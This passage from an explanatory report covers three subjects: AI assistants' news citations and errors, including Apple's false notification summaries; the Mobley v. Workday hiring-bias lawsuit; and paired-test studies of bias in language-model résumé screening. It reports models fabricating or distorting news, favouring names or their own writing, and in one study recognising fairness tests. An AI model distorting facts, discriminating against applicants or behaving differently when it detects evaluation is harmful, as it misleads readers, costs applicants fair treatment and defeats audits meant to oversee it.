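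Carragher also considered a scenario in which all US search traffic passes through Google's AI Overviews and readers visit outlets in proportion to how often the Overviews cite them. Concentration of US news ownership would rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026. However, nobody has yet shown that traffic follows citations, and the low click rates suggest that many readers visit no outlet at all.

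**Political lean.** Yang classified outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Depending on the company, right-leaning outlets received 0.3% to 1.2% of news citations and left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3%. Most of the rest went to outlets in the centre. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, and notes that audits of ordinary search engines have found a similar lean. The cause is unclear because the assistants also strongly favoured outlets with high quality ratings, and the analysis does not separate that preference from a political one. Users gave the companies little reason to change, since in 1,534 comparisons neither the lean nor the quality of the cited outlets had a detectable effect on which answer people preferred.

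**Language.** In the Hindi part of their test, Suzgun and colleagues found that models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. English sources often lack the local details in a Hindi article, which helps explain the lower scores. Carragher found that when people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Assistants cited state outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic (1.01 times), but cited commercial outlets of the same size at only 0.61 times theirs, so what the paper describes as a preference for state media is at least as much a neglect of commercial outlets.

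Assistants can also miss a country's main news source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 web-search answers from an Icelandic service. None cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, although the service cited alternative outlets that experts had flagged as a concern.

**Licensing and access.** Several outlets near the top of OpenAI's list, including the Financial Times, Axios, Time and Le Monde, had content deals with the company. The deals may have increased their citations, but Yang did not test this, and large, reputable outlets are likely to get both deals and citations. Legal disputes may reduce citations of news outlets. Of 108 sources in the ChatGPT answers that Radio-Canada examined, 58% were from Wikipedia, and the EBU suggests that the lawsuit against OpenAI may be the reason. Suzgun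 and colleagues warn that differences in access to the BBC's pages may have affected their ranking of the chatbots. To test whether deals and blocks affect citations, researchers would need to compare citations of the same outlets before and after each.

### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024 Apple released a feature that condensed iPhone notifications, including news alerts. One false summary, attributed to BBC News, was that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reported that he was alive in a Pennsylvania prison. The BBC had published no such story. Other false alerts with the BBC's logo announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according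 to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*.

This system did not search for or choose sources, so its errors all came from condensing a few lines of text. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) believed that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries, with no human review. He also noted that the feature had shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". If the summaries were made on each phone, the BBC had no way to see them before its readers did, and Apple may have no record of who saw which one.

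Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reported that the BBC asked Apple to fix the problem and that Apple at first declined to comment. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to withdraw the feature. In January 2025 Apple made it "temporarily unavailable" for news and entertainment apps, though this did not correct the alerts that people had already read. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reported that, for other apps, a test version of the next update put the summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen.

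### Who can correct an error

A newspaper can correct an error by amending the article and adding a note for later readers. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so there is no article to amend. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact described this problem in the title of its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A publisher who complains on Monday may be unable to reproduce the error, while the people who asked on Sunday still believe it.

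Publishers have the strongest motive to get errors fixed. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. But publishers control only their own pages, and an assistant can draw a wrong answer from an accurate page. In one answer about bird flu, Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. A publisher can block the crawlers, but the assistant may then answer from a worse source.

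Readers could check the links, at least in principle. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

The AI companies control the search, the instructions and the model. *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, in The News International, says that Reuters asked the four companies for comment on the EBU's findings. OpenAI's researchers had already argued that such errors arise partly because training and testing reward a model for guessing and give no marks for admitting uncertainty. They proposed changing the tests. The EBU's results fit this account, since the assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round.

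Carragher argues that no media regulator holds AI systems to account for the sources they cite. According to the German broadcaster DW, the EBU's members are pressing EU and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism, and they want independent monitoring of assistants. The EBU also wants AI companies to publish their error rates regularly for each language and market.

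Strauss and colleagues propose a standard log of every search an assistant makes, the pages it retrieves and the pages it cites. They argue that the tools for this already exist. With such a log, a publisher could tell whether an assistant had retrieved its article and misreported it or had never found it, two problems that need different fixes. The log would not show why the model used one retrieved page and not another.

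## The Workday lawsuit and who answers for an automated rejection

Job applicants cannot see the score behind a rejection, so they may not know whether to blame the employer, its software or neither. The leading US lawsuit over who is responsible for an automated rejection is *Mobley v. Workday*.

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and job applications. The company says it has more than 11,500 customer organisations (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that companies using its platform turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating, and no court has yet decided whether its software discriminated.

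A hundred rejections can happen without any bias. In the ICO's example of a scheme with 10,000 applicants, the success rate was 1%. At that rate, an applicant has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being rejected 100 times in a row. Mobley therefore needs evidence of how the software treats groups of applicants, and Workday and its customers hold most of it.

### The 2024 rulings on vendor liability

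US laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers and employment agencies, so Mobley first had to explain why they covered a software vendor. In his original complaint, he called Workday an employment agency. Workday asked Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

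Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. One defect, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024), was that Mobley had not alleged whether the tools screened people by the employer's criteria, by Workday's own algorithms or by a mix of the two. An applicant cannot see this from outside. Courts can make a company hand over such evidence, in a process called discovery, but usually only after a judge has allowed the complaint to proceed.

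Mobley's new complaint argued that Workday was an "indirect employer" or the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace recounts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief in support. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024), Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because, as the law firm Seyfarth explains, Mobley had offered no support for the claim that Workday recruited or solicited candidates. But she let the agent theory proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate a traditional hiring task, rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools.

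Lin restated the limit of this theory in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If an employer sorts applicants by age in an Excel spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a certain age, the software's vendor is not liable as an agent, because the software only carries out the employer's rule. Workday's liability therefore depends on whether its software does more than that.

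Mobley had also accused Workday of intentional discrimination and, under California law, of aiding and abetting discrimination, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. After the 2024 rulings he pursued only federal claims of disparate impact based on race, age and disability, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, such as people over 40, even if nobody intended it to.

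### What Workday's tools do with an application

The suit now challenges three features: Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. Workday stresses that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. Workday says in *Concept*, a 2023 page of its guide for administrators, that the comparison uses machine learning. Recruiters see a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The software gives extra weight to required skills and ignores total years of work, how long an applicant used a skill and how recently they acquired it. That removes some obvious ways to penalise older people, but the software might still favour terms that younger applicants tend to use for the same skill. It can also show "low" when an application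 isn't in English or contains too little information about skills, so a recruiter may mistake an application that the software couldn't score for a weak one.

Spotlight comes from HiredScore, a company that Workday now owns. It grades applicants from A to D by how well their résumés match the job description, and a D means the applicant doesn't meet the basic requirements. In its HiredScore manual, Workday (2026) calls grades the most efficient way to screen candidates and says that people with top grades are the most likely to reach an interview. It also says that someone with a C or D may still be a great fit. Recruiters can change a grade, but to raise a low one they first have to look at an application near the bottom of the list. Fetch, the third feature, searches past applicants and suggests some of them for new jobs.

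Workday describes these as matching and machine-learning tools, and it added a language model to Spotlight only in August 2026. According to Workday's release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), the model checks each qualification separately against the résumé and gives the recruiter a plain-language explanation that points to the relevant passages. An applicant who meets every basic qualification gets an A or B. Customers who don't request this version keep the older algorithm.

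The language model therefore cannot explain the rejections that led to the lawsuit, but it could matter in later rejections. Workday advertises that the model can assess "nuanced or non-numeric requirements". The more the software assesses such requirements, the harder it will be to compare it to a spreadsheet. Workday also sells a conversational agent that screens applicants for basic qualifications, according to its data sheet on recruiting agents (Workday, 2026). That agent probably uses a language model too, but it is not among the three features at issue.

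The speed of Mobley's rejections is weak evidence that any of these tools caused them. Candidate Skills Match scores most applications in an hourly batch, and new applicants typically take 5 to 15 minutes to appear in HiredScore. A "kill question" can end an application immediately without AI.

Applicants cannot tell these cases apart, or even know whether the employer had switched on an AI feature. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's skills score. The court has ordered Workday to hand over a list of every company that uses its AI hiring tools, according to *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026).

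### The age claim and its missing data

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a type of lawsuit that people join by opting in. It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the application automatically.

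Workday argued that nobody met this definition because the company does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin pointed to its website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and reasoned that a "low" skills score could count as a denied recommendation. Workday also argued that any effect would vary between employers. Lin answered that the plaintiffs could use common evidence to show whether the system as a whole disadvantages people over 40.

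In her 2025 order, she also clarified that applicants who want the court to stop the practice don't have to show that they would have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury. Applicants who want money may have to show more.

The plaintiffs only had to meet a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday correctly responded that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026).

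Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period the lawsuit covers, and warned that the lawsuit could have hundreds of millions of plaintiffs. The 1.1 billion includes rejections in which AI played no part. More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective. It argues that, for the overwhelming majority of people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. In their statements, the plaintiffs mention 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that had not. On those numbers, fewer than one in five of the employers could have used the tools on the plaintiffs.

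Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers turn them down, so they would report rejections from both sets whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications at employers that used the tools.

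Such a test needs applicants' ages. Workday's strongest argument is that the data from discovery contain none, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant disadvantage for people over 40, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disadvantage. If Workday's account is accurate, they have not yet measured the disadvantage they allege. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age.

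### The 2026 rulings and the next hearing

In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three people and claims of sex discrimination to the case. Workday asked Lin to dismiss the recent additions, and on 22 June 2026 she mostly refused, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report.

Workday had argued that California's discrimination law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin ruled that the law could still apply, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. If that reasoning holds, applicants across the country could sue California-based vendors under California law.

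She also let the case proceed on a claim that the software weeds out disabled people through indirect signs of disability or illness, such as employment gaps. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", and not at traits such as race, age or disability. That does not fully answer the claim, because a system can disadvantage disabled people through employment gaps without receiving information about disability. The HiredScore manual describes how the software calculates employment gaps and displays them on a candidate's profile. It does not list them as a factor in the grade, so any harm might come from a recruiter who sees the gap.

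Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts in other circuits have held that only existing employees can bring such claims, so a later appeal could still end the federal age claim.

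By September the plaintiffs were seeking to turn the case into a class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). A class can include people who never signed up. Workday opposes this too, arguing that the proposed classes cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Lin will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027.

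### Who is responsible for a rejection

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions [the plaintiffs] challenge". Consistent with that position, Workday's *Steps*, a 2026 setup page for Candidate Skills Match, makes customers responsible for complying with the law, including any testing that discrimination law requires. Workday also does its own bias testing of the feature and reserves the right to change it.

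Employment lawyers and the EEOC hold employers responsible for the tools they use, according to Sellers, so an employer has a poor defence if it replies that it didn't build the model and cannot inspect it. But an employer that can't inspect the model may not be able to tell what caused a gap it finds between groups.

Workday's tests are of limited help. The company hired a firm called Secretariat to study Spotlight's grades for applicants to jobs at Workday in the New York City area. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports no evidence of disparate impact. But the study covered six months and only the five job profiles with the most applications, and it left out people who had not given their race or gender. Workday warns that results may differ at other employers.

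Different legal theories deal with different parts of this problem.

| Obstacle for the applicant | Legal theory | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer blames the vendor | Employers answer for discrimination by the tools they use | The EEOC's stated view; Mobley has not sued any employer |
| The vendor blames the employer's choices | The vendor acts as the employer's agent | Lin allowed the claim in 2024; no finding on the facts |
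| The vendor and the applicant are in different states | California law covers conduct directed from California | Lin allowed the claims in June 2026; no finding on the facts |
| Nobody discloses the score | The score is a consumer report | The Eightfold suit is testing this |

The federal government is unlikely to do much about these obstacles for now, though private plaintiffs can still sue. The EEOC backed Mobley but had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In a June 2026 memo, the federal government went further, arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main law against job discrimination by race or sex, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

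### The Eightfold suit

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* focus on disclosure. They argue that applicant scores from Eightfold, another seller of hiring software, fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law from 1970. On 1 October 2026, Mills still described the case as testing that theory.

The Act covers reports about a person that one company compiles and supplies to others for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant in writing and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The applicant can then dispute errors with the company that compiled it.

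These duties apply whether or not the report is biased. Mobley has to show that software harmed a group, which requires data on thousands of people. The Eightfold plaintiffs would not need that data, because their claim is about what the company owed each applicant. If they win, applicants could learn their scores without first suing, and some might find the evidence of bias that Mobley has struggled to obtain.

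A vendor that gathers facts about applicants from other sources looks more like a credit bureau than one that only compares a résumé with a job posting, so a victory over Eightfold might not extend to every vendor. Workday appears to describe the second kind in *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, which states that HiredScore does not process social media, personal or web data.

Disclosure would also help less if the applicant received only a grade. A grade of C shows that the software found some basic requirements unmet, but not which ones. Spotlight's new language model produces an explanation for each requirement. An applicant could check these explanations against their résumé, but Workday provides them to recruiters.

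## What happens when only the name or wording on a résumé changes

Researchers who run a paired test edit the applications themselves, so unlike the plaintiffs in the Workday case, they don't need data on real applicants' age, race or gender. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a vendor's product, but anyone can run one on a general language model, and many teams have.

### From field experiments to language models

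In the best-known field experiment, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

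*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied the later design but replaced the employer with a language model. The study gave each of 14 models about 6,000 real job adverts, each with invented candidates, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen. Every candidate appeared once with a White name and once with a Black one.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two versions different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White name got a "yes" in 953 of those pairs, and only the Black name in 443. Across all pairs, the gap is 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, slightly more than Kline and his co-authors found among human employers.

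Researchers can submit one résumé to a model under dozens of names because the model has no memory of the earlier versions. A human recruiter would soon become suspicious. But these tests don't involve a real job, and an employer's software may give the same model quite different instructions.

### Ranking and summarising

Some hiring tools rank résumés with a text-matching model, which turns résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and compares them. X's retrieval system compares posts and readers in a similar way. A paired test of these tools measures whose résumés reach the top of the ranking.

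Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models with 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and 120 first names. They checked whether the top-ranked résumés included equal numbers from each group. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and female names in 11.1%. Résumés with Black men's names did worst, losing in up to 100% of tests, depending on the comparison.

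The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. It also depends on the choice of names. One set used White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large body of text, to reflect the US population. Matching name frequencies differently could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests, so the models may have responded partly to how common a name was.

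Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, took the five top-ranked résumés for a job, changed the race or gender suggested by the name, and ranked them again. On average, a changed résumé fell out of the top five 46% of the time.

The researchers also tried changes unrelated to race or gender, such as adding ten small typos or replacing line breaks with spaces. Some of these moved the rankings about as much as a new name did. So part of what looks like bias is general instability, which is still bad for applicants but does not consistently favour one group. The largest group among the top-ranked résumés also varied by model. It was most often White women for Cohere's model and White men for Mistral's.

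Seshadri and colleagues compared the readability, length and tone of the summaries six models wrote of each résumé version. They found significant differences by race in up to 20% of tests and by gender in up to 3%. These are percentages of statistical tests, whereas the 46% is a percentage of résumés, so comparing them does not show that summarising is safer than ranking. A recruiter who reads only the summary could still form a different impression of the same person.

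### Which names the models favour

Most studies that ask a model for a score find a small advantage for women. Gaebler and colleagues found that eight models rated real teaching applications moderately higher when the applicant was presented as a woman rather than a man. The models also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers changed the instructions, removed the interview transcripts, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. A later version of the study covered 11 models, and the differences were often just a few percentage points, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*.

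In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés out of 100. All five favoured women, but most penalised Black men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher on GPT-3.5, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower, according to the researchers' summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). A test that compared only Black and White applicants would have missed most of this, because the gain for Black women nearly cancels the loss for Black men.

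The advantage for women also appears when models compare two candidates directly. A researcher writing in City Journal asked 22 models to choose between two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. All 22 chose women more often. They also strongly favoured whichever résumé came first.

In the tests by Gao and colleagues, nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 newer models with results for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

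Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant gap. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, and the margin of error allows a gap of at most about half a point. The study used only 12 basic applications in each field, so it provides weaker evidence about unusual résumés.

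A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models afterwards what each ranking request was for. When the four applications differed only in name, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they always ranked the candidates equal. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned such a test, and the ranking results come from this disguised version.

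The most recent study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found a gender gap in the opposite direction. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models, most of them fairly old, to estimate a salary. Every model gave men a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior one.

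The versions differed in wording as well as names. Women's résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and men's words such as "decisive", because people often describe men and women that way. Keita and colleagues then gave 300 résumés identical wording. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior role. Where this effect was clear, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. Wording explained the rest, which a test that changes only names would miss.

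### Why the results disagree

Four of these studies tested GPT-3.5, and their results show how much depends on the task.

| Test of GPT-3.5 | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Women rated higher | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants rated higher |
| An and colleagues | Score invented résumés out of 100 | Women scored higher | Black men scored lower than White men, Black women higher than White women |
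| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to a phone screen | Men favoured by 1.9 points | White names favoured by 2.1 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men given higher estimates | Less consistent across models than gender |

A model's age is a poor guide to which group it will favour. Gao and colleagues attribute the shift towards Black and female names to post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also suspect post-training in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). This is plausible, but Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and it favoured women in two other studies. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the disagreement.

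**Type of model.** Wilson and Caliskan's text-matching models were all built from a version of Mistral trained only to predict the next word. They probably missed much of the post-training that makes chatbots avoid discrimination, which could explain why their results look more like those of human employers.

**Occupation.** *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found that GPT gave women lower scores in occupations where most workers are men. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs, where a man's name helped an applicant for a truck driver's job and a woman's name helped an applicant for a nursing job. But An and colleagues found that women scored higher in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

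Gaebler and colleagues found that rewording the instructions made little difference, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. Adding context may matter more, since Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates when they added realistic details to the prompt.

An employer therefore can't rely on a published test of the same model. It would have to test its own instructions on applications like those it receives, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

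### What two points mean for 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 equally qualified people apply for jobs, half with names from one group and half with names from another. The model passes 35% of the first group and 33% of the second, so 1,750 people advance from the first and 1,650 from the second. If the employer has 3,400 interview places, an unbiased model would have given each group 1,700, so the bias has moved 50 places from the second group to the first.

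The same gap of two percentage points matters more when few people pass. If the pass rates are 3% and 1% and each group has 5,000 people, 150 advance from one group and 50 from the other, a ratio of three to one. New York City's law on hiring tools uses a ratio of this kind, so how alarming a small gap in points looks can vary from audit to audit.

The employer might not notice the first gap. With 5,000 applicants in each group and pass rates near 35%, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 points. A two-point gap barely exceeds that, and the employer cannot assume that the groups are equally qualified. A paired test can detect much smaller gaps because it compares each application with an altered copy of itself.

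An average also hides many individual changes. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by three points overall, but it gave different answers to the two versions of the résumé in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of those changes cancelled out in the average, though a real applicant would still have gained or lost an interview because of a name. If many employers used the same model in the same way, some applicants could lose interviews repeatedly.

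A model could treat every group alike and still reject better-qualified applicants, and such mistakes may harm applicants more than name effects do. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had every relevant qualification of the other and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and many models did worse. Some failures were refusals to choose. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one anyway, and in jobs such as software engineering some favoured Black and women candidates.

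### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write their applications, and their choice of model can affect the result. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

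After adjusting for writing quality, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. This figure is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one. At 82%, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In a simulation, applicants whose summaries were written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted for interviews than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation.

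Some of this may be a general preference for AI-written prose. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with those of another model, DeepSeek-V3, it chose DeepSeek's more often.

The effect is much smaller when the evaluating model is given more information. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they were given only the letter, the most favored writing model gained 0.45 points on average. When they were also given the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points, and the strongest preference of any model for its own letters was 0.22 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their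 CVs alone.

Small advantages can still matter when candidates are close. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote the letters. Small models that people can run free on a laptop produced the lowest-scoring letters, so applicants who can't pay for a better model may be at a disadvantage. Pagan and colleagues did not include letters written by people, so their smaller figures do not rule out a large penalty for applicants who write their own.

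Employers can reduce the preference with fairly simple changes. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's self-preference to 30%. But the two small models can outvote the large one, and the study does not show that the panel chose better candidates.

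### How far people follow a biased recommendation

Employers often say a person makes the final decision, which would help if that person corrected the model's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this with 528 participants recruited online in the United States. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted which group got two.

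The participants saw recommendations designed to look like an AI's. For high-paid jobs, they chose a White majority 49% of the time without recommendations. When the recommendations favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, a level based on tests of real models, participants chose a White majority 75% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the recommendations included only White candidates, and 9% of the time when they included only candidates from the other group.

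People who called the recommendations poor still followed them to some extent. For high-paid jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand shifted some choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how closely a careful recruiter would follow a tool. The four main candidates were equally good, so agreeing with the AI never meant choosing a weaker one, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. The participants were not necessarily recruiters, and four minutes is a short time for the task. But the ICO suspected that managers at many employers don't look at low-scoring applications, and those managers would have even less chance to notice a bias.

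### Human bias and the benefits of AI interviews

The human screeners that a model would replace are often biased too. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field studies in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, with little change over time. Several of the newest models show smaller racial gaps than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. The comparison is rough because people and models make different numbers of callbacks, but replacing a human screener with one of these models could plausibly reduce discrimination against Black applicants.

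What it would do for older or disabled applicants is much less clear. Keita and colleagues also cite an analysis of field experiments that found discrimination against these groups to be at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. The tests of language models described here looked at race and gender, so they provide little evidence about the age claim against Workday.

The strongest evidence that AI can improve hiring comes from its use in job interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel that assigned 53,660 applications to either an AI interviewer or a human one. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. The experiment involved one recruitment company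 and mostly entry-level service jobs, and some applicants refused to talk to the AI or had technical problems.

An interview can help because it tests the skills that applicants list on their résumés. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), about 21% of the people who completed an AI interview had listed a required technical skill for which the AI gave them its lowest grade. Five months later, 41% of shortlisted candidates from the group offered an AI interview reported a new job, compared with 16% of those who had skipped the interview. Motivation probably explains some of that difference, and the researchers had no data on how well anyone performed once hired.

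## New York City's law on auditing hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, one of the first US laws on AI in employment, bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

### What employers must do

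The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give people a score, category, rank or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It covers job applicants and employees seeking promotion, and the job must normally be tied to an office in the city. According to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), screening at any stage counts, but searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply does not. Workday's Fetch, which suggests past applicants for new jobs, may therefore fall outside the law.

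The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. Only the employer is required to make sure an audit takes place, though a vendor can arrange one that several customers share.

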